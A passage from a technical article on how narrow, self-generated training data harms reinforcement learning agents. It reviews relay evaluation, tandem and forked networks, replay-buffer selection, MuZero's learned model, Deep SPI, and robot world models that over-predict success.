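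The missing-variable explanation does not fit the *Amidar* example with one filled-in segment. If the network's features had omitted filled-in segments, the agent would have played as usual. Its behaviour changed completely, so the network must have been responding to the extra segment. The agent apparently reacted too strongly to something that should have made little difference, whereas PPO failed in the Frozen T-Maze because it ignored something it should have used.

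Witty and colleagues also measured the distance between test and training states in the features of the network's last hidden layer. The distances were largest for the boards with filled-in segments and random starting places, where the agent did worst. The researchers did not find another possible failure they describe, in which a network gives similar features to states that differ in important ways.

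Narrow data could still be the underlying cause. On a settled route, each pattern of filled-in segments occurs with only one player position and one next move, so the network could use the pattern to track progress, just as the agent in "Watch the Time" could use the step count. An extra filled-in segment would produce a pattern that matches no point on the route. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for both the large distances and the agent's tendency to stand still.

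A further experiment suggests that the benefit of random openings did not come from better image features. Witty and colleagues froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers for 25 million steps on a version of the game in which the enemies moved differently. If random openings had produced more useful features, the agents trained with them should have learned the new version better, but they did not consistently do so. The benefit may instead come from how the later layers use the features.

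Most of the *Amidar* evidence also comes from unreachable states. Failure in those states shows that the agent's rule doesn't extend beyond its experience, but more exploration could not have supplied the missing examples. The tests in which the agent took over from people are better evidence about a policy that has narrowed its own data. Random openings nearly doubled the reward in those tests too.

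The robots' agents, by contrast, receive the positions and speeds of the body's parts directly, so they don't have to extract them from an image. Lan and colleagues did not examine the features of the policy networks. SAC assigns low action values to unfamiliar states, so some part of it distinguishes them from familiar ones. But SAC estimates action values in a separate network from the policy, so the policy network could still have lost the information that distinguishes these states.

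The results for Ant suggest that how often agents fail in unfamiliar states depends heavily on how hard the body is to control. The states of different agents were also well separated for this robot, yet it rarely fell. Its four legs keep it upright while the agent returns to its usual gait, whereas a Humanoid leaning the wrong way needs the right response almost at once.

To separate these explanations, researchers could freeze all but the last layer of a policy network and retrain that layer on states reached by strangers. If the agent then stopped falling, the frozen features must have contained enough information to keep it upright. If it kept falling, the features would be a more likely cause.

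### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A study of a simulated humanoid that plays football comes close to such an experiment. In *MESSI*, Peng, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained one network to perform eight skills, each from its own set of starting states. The humanoid shot successfully in 77.9% of attempts from the usual starting states for shooting, but in only 19.8% when it had to shoot straight after dribbling. Retraining the whole network on these transitions raised success after dribbling to 57.3% but reduced success from the usual starting states to 54.8%.

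Peng and colleagues then left the network unchanged and added a small adapter, a set of extra weights about 7% as large as the network, that was active only after a change of skill. Shooting after dribbling rose to 61.8%, and performance from the usual starts did not change. This small correction closed most of the gap, which suggests that the network already had much of the information it needed. But the adapter also acted on some of the early layers and could have extracted new information there, so the result isn't proof.

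Varied starts can also make an agent worse at some skills. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, trained a controller for a humanoid robot and began some episodes in states where another skill had just ended. In simulation, this raised success at kicking after dribbling from 78.0% to 87.5%, although success from the usual starts hardly changed. But success at stopping a moving ball fell from 71.0% to 53.0% after dribbling and from 98.1% to 83.1% from the usual starts, so the loss was not specific to switching between skills. The robot had started blocking fast passes with an outstretched leg, and the ball bounced too far away.

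Even without these varied starts, the controller succeeded in at least 68.5% of takeovers for every combination of skills. PPO did much worse on Lan and colleagues' Humanoid, though the two tests define success differently. One likely reason for the gap is that a single policy performed all the skills, so its training data already included the positions each skill left the body in.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) addressed the objection that altered states may be harder. It changed Atari games in ways that should make them easier or leave the difficulty about the same, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. The study tested agents on 17 games and recruited 128 people to play 15 of them. People performed as well as before on many of the altered games, while every type of agent did significantly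 worse overall. The agents had trained with sticky actions, but that amount of randomness did not prevent the decline.

These games provide less direct evidence about narrow data. In *Pong*, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from the paddle. Blüml and colleagues removed this clue by making the opponent stand still after returning the ball. But the correlation between paddle and ball comes from the game's programming, so it would appear in any policy's data, even a random one's. Stopping the opponent also changes how the game works, whereas relay evaluation changes only where the agent starts.

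Researchers have run similar tests on whether language models can continue from reasoning they would not have produced themselves. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted a model's correct solution with the beginning of its reasoning about a different problem. They tested 15 models on mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. After the interruption, the models reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. The model with the highest ordinary score recovered in only 33.4% of cases, while one of the smallest recovered in 98.4%. Ordinary performance therefore predicted recovery poorly, as it did with the robots. However, the inserted text is unrelated to the problem, so the test resembles the altered *Amidar* boards more than a handover between two competent agents.

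*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate software with a mouse and keyboard. The researchers took runs in which an agent had been succeeding, pushed them off course and let the agent continue. Without prompting, the agents rarely returned to a sound state. When they were explicitly asked to return to an earlier state, and given a screenshot and a description of it, their success rate rose more than tenfold. Some of that gain comes from the extra information. The rest suggests that the agents could often undo the damage but did not try to, so testing only their unprompted behaviour would have made them seem unable to recover.

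## Tandem networks: continuing to train on a fixed agent's data

Relay evaluation tests a network that has stopped learning, so it can't show how further training on a settled policy's data affects the network. An ordinary training run can't show this effect clearly either, because each update changes the agent's behaviour and so the data it collects next. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) removed this feedback by training one network on data produced by another network's choices.

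The idea for tandem networks comes from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

### The tandem experiment

In the tandem experiment, two networks with the same architecture start from different random weights. The active network plays a game and stores its experience in a replay buffer. Both networks then train on the same batches in the same order. The passive network plays only when the researchers evaluate it, and those games are not used for training.

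Both networks used Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimation by choosing the best next action with the current network but taking that action's value from an older copy. Each run lasted 200 million steps, and the buffer held the latest million steps. Ostrovski and colleagues ran 57 Atari games with three random seeds each. For most of their detailed experiments, they used *Breakout*, *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, with at least five seeds.

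The passive network generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues found that after 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the buffer, averaged over the 57 games. Two agents choosing at random among four actions would disagree 75% of the time. Some of these disagreements are harmless because, in games such as *Pong*, many actions have no lasting effect. The networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, and differed more about the others.

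### Forking a trained agent

The forked version of the experiment rules out the possibility that the passive network failed because it started from unlucky weights or never found a good policy. The researchers train an agent normally for part of the run, then freeze its policy and copy its network. The frozen agent keeps playing, and the copy keeps training on the data that agent produces.

At the fork, the copy has the same weights as the frozen agent, so it follows the same policy and plays as well. It then trains on an endless supply of new data from the frozen agent. The frozen agent's policy never changes, so any decline in the copy's play must come from further training on a settled policy's experience.

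The copy's score fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. An ordinary converged agent is better protected because it acts on its own mistakes and can learn from the results. The forked experiment therefore shows how narrow data affect a network without this correction, a harsher condition than in most long training runs.

### How an untried action gets a wrong value

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to extrapolation error, a network's error on state-action pairs that are rare or missing in its data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had already studied this error in 2019 and seen a passive learner fail in a similar set-up.

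The office robot can illustrate how the error arises. Suppose that on coffee errands it always goes forward at square B of the corridor, where it could also turn through a side door. Going forward is worth 0.8 and turning is worth 0.5. DQN's last layer has separate weights for each action, so Q(s, a) = φ(s)·Wₐ, where φ(s) are the features of the state. Training on other squares can change the features of B, as in this invented example:

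| | Features of B | Weights for forward | Value of forward | Weights for turning | Value of turning |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| At the fork | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.8 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| After more training | (1, 2) | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.8 | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 |

The second feature has doubled and the weight for going forward has halved, so the network's prediction for going forward is still correct and the training loss at B is unchanged. But the predicted value of turning has doubled, although the robot never turned there and the weights for turning haven't changed. A lookup table would have kept the old value of 0.5.

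Bootstrapping then spreads the error to earlier squares. Let A be the square before B, with no reward on the way and a discount factor of 0.9. The correct target for going forward at A is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but the highest estimated value at B is now 1.0, so the target becomes 0.90. One square earlier, the target rises from about 0.65 to 0.81. The robot goes forward at these squares all the time, but the extra data don't correct the estimates because the targets themselves are wrong.

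If the robot were acting for itself, it would now turn at B and find that turning is worth only 0.5. If each update removed a tenth of the error, five updates would bring the estimate below 0.8 and the robot would go forward again. The copy rarely gets this correction because the frozen robot turns only when it picks that action at random, about once in 400 visits if it has four actions and picks randomly 1% of the time.

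An underestimate would do less damage here because the copy would keep avoiding the action, whereas a small overestimate can change what the agent does.

### Is bootstrapping the cause?

To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on targets computed by the active one, so both networks received the same sequence of targets. In the example, the target at A would then stay at 0.72. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but most of the gap in scores remained, except in the easiest games.

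The researchers also removed bootstrapping from the forked experiment by training the copy to predict the returns that the frozen agent actually received, which is ordinary supervised learning. The copy's prediction error on the frozen agent's data fell, but its play collapsed. The copy still has to rank actions it has hardly seen, and accurate predictions for the usual action don't ensure that it ranks the others correctly. When the researchers gave the copy new random weights before this training, its prediction error also fell, but it never played better than a random agent. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on starting from features that the original agent had specialised for its own play.

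Bootstrapping worsens the problem but isn't needed to cause it. These results also show that a policy can fail while its training error falls. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in agents that use a world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action. Performance collapsed in five of eight runs with identical code, while the world model's error on held-out data kept falling.

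### How the data affect the gap

Making the active agent act more randomly helped the passive agent. In the ordinary tandem experiment, the randomness also made the active agent play worse, so the researchers compared the two agents' scores as a ratio. The forked version gives a cleaner comparison because the frozen network is the same at every level of randomness. In that version, the copy kept much more of its original performance when the frozen agent acted more randomly. Sticky actions made no substantial difference, probably because they repeat the agent's previous action and so add few new ones.

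The variety of the data also mattered more than the quantity. When Ostrovski and colleagues froze the replay buffer instead of the policy, the copy trained on a fixed set of a million steps from many slightly different versions of the agent. It still collapsed, but more slowly than the copy with unlimited new data from one policy. In the ordinary tandem experiment, a larger buffer mostly delayed the passive network's decline, whereas a larger buffer was enough for DQN in the Frozen T-Maze.

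The frozen policy's data match its own behaviour perfectly. But once the copy prefers a different action, the relevant distribution is the one the copy's new policy would produce, and the concentrability ratio for that distribution can be very large.

### Changing what the network can learn

The passive network has the same architecture as the active one, so it must be able to represent a good policy. Extra updates on the same data made it worse, so it doesn't need more training. When the researchers trained it to copy the active network's values for every action, including those the active agent didn't take, the performance gap between the two networks shrank greatly and closed in some games. This supports the idea that the data usually lack information about the actions the agent didn't take.

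The evidence on network size is unclear because the paper's main text says the gap was smaller in wider networks and larger in deeper ones, while its appendix describes the opposite.

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive network share the first few of the active network's five layers and train only the rest. It played better the more layers it shared, and matched the active agent when it trained only the last one. In the forked version, freezing all but the last layer greatly reduced the collapse, but freezing fewer layers hardly helped.

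One explanation is that the last layer has separate weights for each action. If B's features are fixed, training the robot to go forward changes only the weights for going forward, so it can't raise the value of turning. Once the earlier layers can change too, every update can alter the values of all the actions.

This is the tandem study's most direct evidence about representations. The active agent's features were good enough that a last layer trained on the narrow data could work, and much of the damage came from letting those data change the features. But the researchers didn't examine which information the features gained or lost, and a network with fewer trainable layers also has fewer weights that training can change for the worse. The copy may therefore still represent every variable it needs but misjudge some actions, unlike the agent in the Frozen T-Maze, which stopped using the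 signal.

### Adding some of the passive agent's own experience

If the passive copy fails because it never gets to test its mistakes, letting it act some of the time should help. Ostrovski and colleagues gave each agent its own buffer and trained the passive one on a mixture of data from both. The performance gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of that data was the passive agent's own, and disappeared at 50%.

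Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tested whether this benefit comes only from better coverage in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. The passive agent played 10% of the episodes and the active agent played the rest, but both trained on the same batches from one shared buffer, so their coverage was identical. Across 55 Atari games with five seeds each, the passive agent still did much worse, so an agent also needs enough data about the consequences of its own choices.

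The same problem affects groups of agents that explore separately and pool their experience. In a group of ten, each agent produced a tenth of the data and did worse than a single agent that produced all of its own data. But the agents in the group did better than the passive agent, which suggests the group's wider coverage was useful. Larger buffers helped in some simulated robot tasks but didn't consistently close the gap in Atari. Sharing layers improved the individual agents, partly because it made them behave more alike.

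*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the tandem experiment to DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains its policy inside a learned world model. The study used 31 tasks, mostly with simulated robots, and three seeds for most results. Besides a tandem agent, it included a passive agent that could sample from the active agent's entire history from the start of its own training. Both often did worse than the active agent.

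In a simple maze, the active agent's final route passed through places that were common in its data, with a median of 650 earlier visits. The median was 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. The passive and tandem agents' policies had exploited errors in the world model, which led them into places where the model was even less reliable.

Chen and colleagues also trained passive agents on only the second half of the active agent's experience, when it was already skilled, and they performed worse. Data from an agent that explored for its own sake helped in many tasks, but contained too little relevant behaviour for some difficult ones. For those, rewarding the data-collecting agent for both exploration and success could work better.

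Adding about 10% of the passive agent's own experience restored performance to roughly the active agent's level. Chen and colleagues then let the agent collect new data only when the world model's error on its current behaviour was more than 1.35 times the error on stored data. On average, this gave similar results with 5.7% of its own data. However, the 5.7% doesn't include the regular test runs in the environment needed to measure the error.

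A learned model can also supply the missing experience. *MAD-TD* (2024) found that values often generalised poorly to actions the current policy would take but the buffer didn't contain. Mixing in a small amount of model-generated data for those actions stabilised training when the agent made many updates per step.

### Replay buffers filled by a working controller

Robotics researchers had encountered a related problem earlier, in agents that acted for themselves. In 2015, de Bruin and colleagues observed that a learning controller could fail if all its data came from a good policy without exploration. Their follow-up, *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2016), studied a simulated device that uses electromagnets to move a steel ball to a target position.

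The controller used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm with two networks. One estimates action values, and the other, the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimated values. If the estimates are wrong in part of the state space, the policy learns the wrong actions there.

The buffer held the ten most recent episodes, and the controller explored less and less over time. Its performance, averaged over 30 trials, began to fall after about 1,500 episodes. When the researchers replaced half of the stored experience with simulated steps from random states and actions, its performance didn't decline, and it also did better from new starting states. Training only on these simulated steps made it worse at the original task, because too little of the data came from the states it needed to control precisely.

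Such data require a simulator that can calculate the result of any action in any state. As a practical alternative, de Bruin and colleagues used two buffers. One kept the newest experience, and the other kept varied experience by overwriting whichever stored step had the most similar neighbours. Drawing a quarter of the training samples from the varied buffer worked best of the three proportions they tested and limited the decline.

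de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, followed the forgetting in a controller that had to swing a pendulum upright. Its motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so it first had to swing to one side to build up speed. After 100 episodes, the controller could do this in either direction, although it preferred one. As exploration decreased, the 50 episodes in its buffer came to contain mostly the preferred direction. By episode 390, it could no longer swing up the other way.

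Both directions earn the same reward, so small updates could reverse the controller's preference and make it depend on the skill it had lost. By episode 507, after several such reversals, it could no longer balance the pendulum.

Keeping all past experience, and replaying the steps with the largest prediction errors more often, largely prevented this. A buffer of only 10,000 steps worked equally well with reservoir sampling, which gives every step so far the same chance of being in the buffer. Once the buffer is full, step number i enters with probability 10,000/i and replaces a random entry. After 400,000 steps, the buffer still holds about 250 of the first 10,000 steps, while one that keeps only the newest steps holds none.

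In the 2018 version of the magnet task, a buffer of recent experience gave the best results, and even much larger networks trained on all past data did worse. The magnets' force changes sharply with the ball's position, so the controller needs very accurate values along its usual path. The finding seems to conflict with the 2016 result, but the 2018 buffer held 50 episodes instead of ten, and exploration never fell below a tenth of its initial level.

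On this task, the recent-experience buffer went from best to worst when the controller made 200 decisions a second instead of 50. The same buffer then held only 12.5 episodes, which may be part of the reason. On six other simulated robot tasks where exploration stayed constant, the choice of which experience to keep made much less difference.

An agent that can't keep its old data may still be able to keep what it learned from them. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied agents that trained on a fixed dataset and then lost access to it. Each agent had a behaviour model, which had learned what actions the dataset contained, and a value network, which estimated how good actions were. Refitting the behaviour model to the agent's new experience made it forget actions the agent wasn't currently using. The value network then received too little varied data to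 learn which of those actions were worth using.

Freezing the behaviour model while the rest of the agent kept learning improved results across 35 tasks with three algorithms. In a task where a simulated arm moves two cubes, success after a million further steps was 85% if refitting of the behaviour model stopped immediately and 40% if it never stopped. In a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball, the figures were 71% and 19%. These agents collected their own data throughout, but that wasn't enough to protect them from the effects of continued refitting. Freezing also helped only if the behaviour model had preserved a real choice of actions. When Islam and colleagues used a simpler model that could represent only one cluster of actions in each state, the agent failed to improve.

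## MuZero: a learned model that is accurate mainly for its own policy

Chen and colleagues' passive agents failed partly because their policies had exploited errors in a learned world model. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, depends on such a model for every decision. Its predecessor AlphaZero chose moves in Go and chess by searching possible continuations using the real rules of the game. MuZero searches in much the same way, but it replaces the rules with a model learned from its own play. A search can consider paths the agent never takes, but this can protect the agent from narrow data only if the model predicts those paths well.

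### Predicting rewards without predicting pictures

MuZero learns three functions. The representation function turns the state into a list of numbers, the latent state z. The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward u. The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value. To look three steps ahead, MuZero applies the representation function once and the dynamics function three times.

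The algorithm trains the three functions together. It takes a stretch of recorded play, runs the model through the same actions and compares its predictions with the record at each step. The predicted reward should match the reward the agent received. The predicted value should match the next several rewards plus an estimate of the later ones. The predicted policy should match how often the search tried each action. None of these targets requires the model to reproduce the screen.

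This design is based on value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the right value for each of them, even if it gets other things wrong. The model can therefore leave out the colour of the office walls. If the set contains only the office robot's settled policy, the model can also leave out the order in the printer room, because the robot's position already predicts the reward there. Planning compares many policies, and it is guaranteed to find the best one only if the model is value-equivalent for every deterministic policy. MuZero's data, however, come only from the policies it has followed.

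### How the errors grow away from the agent's policy

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the model falls short of this ideal. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game *Breakout*. All three environments were deterministic, and the agents could observe the full state. They saved copies of each agent throughout training.

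Their value prediction error compares the real and predicted rewards for a sequence of h actions from a given state:

error = | Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ uₖ |

Both sums run from k = 0 to h − 1, where rₖ is the reward the environment gives at step k and uₖ is the reward the model predicts. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. If the pole falls after four steps of a ten-action sequence but the model predicts a reward of 1 at all ten steps, the error is about 5.9 with the study's discount factor of 0.997. To evaluate a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged the difference over the sequences the policy would produce and then took the absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

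The model was not fully value-equivalent even for the agent's own policy. Its error was close to zero over the first few steps but grew steadily with the horizon, up to the five or ten steps used in training.

He and colleagues then measured the model's error on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. In each state, they ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error grew as the sequences became less likely. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's policy became more deterministic.

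In a second test, He and colleagues used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. This makes it less convincing to explain the model's errors on unlikely sequences by saying that those sequences are harder to predict. A good Cart Pole agent keeps the pole up, so every reward on its usual path is 1, while a bad sequence lets the pole fall at a moment the model has to predict. A skilled Cart Pole policy should therefore be the easiest kind to predict, yet early models made large errors about later policies in both Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, where the test covered only five steps, but extending the horizon to 50 steps made the overall pattern more pronounced.

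These early errors affect learning because, if the model undervalues a better policy, searching longer in that model won't reveal that the policy is better.

### Searching with and without the learned policy

MuZero's search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds up a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. At each point in the tree, it follows the action with the highest score:

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √N / (1 + N(a))

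Q(z, a) is the search's current estimate of the action's value, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action at z, and N is the total for all actions. The constant c is about 1.25 in short searches. π(a | z) is the probability the policy network assigns to the action, so the search favours actions that already have a high probability under the network.

Suppose the search has tried one action 49 times and no others. An untried action with a policy probability of 0.01 gets a bonus of 1.25 × 0.01 × 7 ≈ 0.09. If the search instead gave each of four actions a probability of 0.25, the bonus would be 1.25 × 0.25 × 7 ≈ 2.2, and the search would almost certainly try the untried action next.

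He and colleagues compared ordinary guided search with a free search that gave every action the same probability. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random continuations inside the model, so the results would depend on the model itself. In Cart Pole, free search partly worked but did much worse than the same search with the real environment's rules. In Lunar Lander and *Breakout*, it failed completely.

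Guided search did better, and with enough simulations it improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, although by much less than search with the real rules. In Breakout, it never beat the policy network. The complete MuZero agent, which also uses its value network, outperformed the policy network in all three environments, so some of the usual benefit of planning may come from the value estimates.

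Guidance normally saves time by directing the search to promising actions, so with the real rules, free search should catch up as the number of simulations grows. The gap did not close in the same way with the learned model. To find out why, He and colleagues examined Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. Guided search stayed closer to the policy network's action probabilities, and the model made smaller errors along the paths that guided search simulated. The guidance thus keeps the search among actions that occurred often enough in training for the model to predict their results.

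The same protection limits how much the agent can improve. The policy network learns to imitate the search, so an action the search rarely tries remains unlikely. The agent then collects little data about that action, and the model stays inaccurate for it. During training, MuZero mixes random noise into the policy's action probabilities at the start of each search, which weakens this cycle but doesn't remove it.

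He and colleagues suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the network a better representation for predicting values and policies. They did not examine the latent states, so a wrong prediction for an unusual action could mean either that the latent state lacks a variable or that the dynamics function handles unfamiliar actions badly. They also expect that a model trained to reconstruct observations might generalise better from little data, because it has more to learn from each example.

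### Deep SPI: limiting each change of policy

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, turn the idea of staying close to familiar behaviour into a rule with a mathematical guarantee. SPI (safe policy improvement) means updating a policy without making it substantially worse.

Delgrange and colleagues describe two ways an update can go wrong. In the first, which they call an out-of-trajectory world model, the current policy almost never takes an action that leads to a region where every reward is negative. Errors about this region hardly affect the model's average loss, so the model may predict a reward of 20 there. A policy that plans with the model will then go straight to that region.

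The second problem, a confounding policy update, is related to policy confounding. Suppose the agent reaches state A 80% of the time and state B 20% of the time, and its representation merges them. Its usual action has the same value in both. An alternative earns +2 in A and −10 in B. If the agent tries the alternative only in A, it may switch to that action in both states, and its average reward becomes 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. The agent had almost no reason to separate the two states when learning from the old data, but the value of its new action depends on which state it is in.

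Deep SPI requires the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one to stay between 2 − C and C in every state, for some C between 1 and 2. The theory assumes this limit is strict, but PPO's clipping only discourages larger changes.

The guarantee also requires C to be less than 1/γ. If D is the largest ratio in an update, the probability of a path with t actions can grow by a factor of at most Dᵗ, while discounting multiplies the weight of its last reward by γᵗ. The combined factor (γD)ᵗ shrinks with t only if D < 1/γ. Otherwise, small changes at each step could compound into a large change in the states that matter, and the old data would no longer limit the error.

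With D below this limit, the main theorem guarantees that

real improvement ≥ improvement in the model − ζ

ζ = T · (L_R/γ + K·L_P) · [1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)]

T is the average episode length under the old policy. L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next latent states, measured on the old policy's data. K is larger when the model's values can change sharply between nearby latent states.

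The theorem assumes that every episode ends, that γ is above 0.5 and that the representation stays fixed during the policy update. It also assumes that the new policy doesn't add or remove possible actions, and that the model is smooth, meaning that nearby latent states have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. A companion theorem shows that if the model's errors are small, states with very different values are likely to remain apart in the representation after a limited update.

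These conditions are hard to meet. With γ = 0.99, an action's probability can rise by only about 1% per update, so raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 takes about 70 updates. If D is 1.005 and episodes last 100 steps, ζ is about 30,000 times the combined model error. The theorem could then guarantee a real improvement only if the model predicted a very large gain or got almost everything right.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, adapts PPO by subtracting the model's prediction errors from the advantage before PPO applies its clipping. Training the representation also changes the policy, because the policy acts on the representation's output. Putting the errors inside the clipped objective discourages overly large changes of this kind. An older method, DeepMDP, adds the same errors as a separate training objective, so the clipping doesn't apply to them.

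Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI in a small maze that the agent sees as an image. The agent enters an upper corridor 80% of the time and a lower one 20% of the time. Each step to the right earns 1. In the last cell, moving up earns about 5 in the upper corridor and −47 in the lower one. PPO's network merged its representations of the two last cells, and the agent always moved right. DeepSPI kept the representations separate. Over ten runs, the median return was about 4.8 for PPO and about 8 for DeepSPI. The agent visited both corridors regularly, so this failure concerns a rarely useful action more than a rarely visited place.

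On 57 Atari games with sticky actions, DeepSPI did better overall than both PPO and PPO with DeepMDP's objective. It predicted the next latent state more accurately than DeepMDP, but its reward predictions were no more accurate. A run took about 62 minutes, compared with 17 for PPO. The scores came from ordinary play, so they don't show whether the agents coped better with unfamiliar states. The Atari runs used the default settings of a standard PPO implementation, and the clipping range may well have been wider than the theorem allows.

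Learning entirely inside the model was harder. DreamSPI, a variant that trained its policy on imagined trajectories, made progress in several games, but its median score was below PPO's. Limiting the updates also doesn't add missing experience. If someone blocks the office corridor, the robot leaves its usual path at once, even if its policy changed slowly during training.

### Robot models that predict success

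The largest recent tests of world models trained on narrow data come from robotics. Many of these models generate video of what a robot arm will do next, given its planned actions. They train mostly on successful demonstrations. The data are narrow because of how people collect and select them rather than because a policy is converging, but they similarly lack examples of what other actions would do.

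*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the action is redundant for fitting such data, just as the order was in the printer room. Suppose the dataset contains only one action, π(x), for each situation x. Then any model f(x, a) that uses the action fits the training data exactly as well as h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which ignores it. More data of the same kind therefore can't rule out that a trained model will ignore the action, though the result doesn't prove that it will.

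*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) tested 12 versions of current models on actions that should fail, such as releasing an object too early or gripping it too weakly. It calls the tendency to predict success anyway optimism bias. One model, DreamDojo, correctly showed failure in 48.7% of these cases. After further training on demonstrations from a humanoid robot, it predicted completion of 92% of ordinary tasks, up from 14%, but correctly showed failure in only 23.1% of the cases that should fail. Part of this drop may be misleading, because a model that rarely depicts a completed task will also rarely depict a false success. A version seven times larger correctly showed failure in 12.8% of cases both before and after the extra training.

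These models generate every frame, so having to reproduce the scene is evidently not enough to make a model accurate for unusual actions. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the error in the position of objects that a simulated gripper pushed, tilted or dropped. A baseline that repeated the first frame was off by 9.4 pixels on average. The best of five pretrained models was off by 8.4, and two did worse than the baseline. One reason may be that the objects fill only a small part of the picture, so mistakes about them add little to the total error.

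### Adding failures and exploration

To repair existing models, Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations and changed the actions from a chosen moment onwards. They ran the altered actions in a simulator to see whether the task succeeded, then trained the model on the failures and successes. They compared training on these altered demonstrations with training on new failures from the robot's own policy, keeping the number of failures and the amount of training the same. The model should predict a high value for attempts that succeed and a low value for attempts that fail.

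| Added failures | Failures given a value above 0.5 | Average value, failures | Average value, successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| From the robot's policy | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| From altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

The policy's own failures mostly made all of the model's predictions more pessimistic. The altered demonstrations taught it to distinguish failures from successes, probably in part because they include different actions from the same situation. But the test failures came from the same kinds of alteration, which favoured this method.

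The repair also worked on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. After training only on successful demonstrations, the model wrongly predicted success for 27 of 30 failing attempts, as judged by an automatic measure. After the repair, it did so for 10. But better predictions did not make the robots more capable. In another simulator, a version trained on both failed and successful grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 for the original model. Longer training raised the number of successes to 26.

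Zhao and colleagues trained one model only on successful holding and another on equal parts of successful holding and attempts in which the gripper closed without securing the object. The mixed data reduced the position error for failed grasps from 12.8 to 10.5 pixels, but raised it for successful holding from 7.1 to 7.3. The average error over the whole test set fell from 7.7 to 7.1.

Failures can also come from earlier versions of the policy. *WorldGuide* (2026) combines deliberate disturbances in a simulator with failures from copies of the policy saved during training. The disturbances produce obvious mistakes, while the partly trained policies produce near misses, such as letting go of an object slightly too soon.

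In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) compared several ways of collecting new data. They first trained a model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in states rare in the training data. They then gave it 50 episodes for each of ten new tasks. In the table, prediction gain is the improvement in image accuracy over repeating the last frame, and the planning score measures how well an agent performs the tasks by searching with the model.

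| Source of new data | Prediction gain (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources together | +4.0 | 0.390 |

The curiosity method steered the agent towards states where the model's predictions seemed unreliable. It needed no skilled demonstrator, yet planning with its data scored about 90% as high as planning with expert data. Data from random actions improved the predictions almost as much as expert data did, but led to a lower planning score than adding no new data. Each task had only three test episodes, so small differences between the scores may be due to chance. The combined dataset also contained more episodes than any single source.

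Expert data did well here partly because the model had already trained on varied behaviour in 200 other tasks. Hansen and Wang also point out that planning for a particular goal mainly tests the model near successful behaviour. Data from human play gave clearly better predictions than expert data but the same planning score, so such a planning test can miss improvements in states that a successful agent rarely visits.

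## Four Rooms: exploring at the start of every episode

Data from random actions improved Hansen and Wang's world model but worsened planning with it. An agent that explores to widen its training data faces a similar difficulty, because it collects experience in states where it doesn't yet know what to do. *Exploration Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) examines when such experience helps, starting with a task small enough to list every state.

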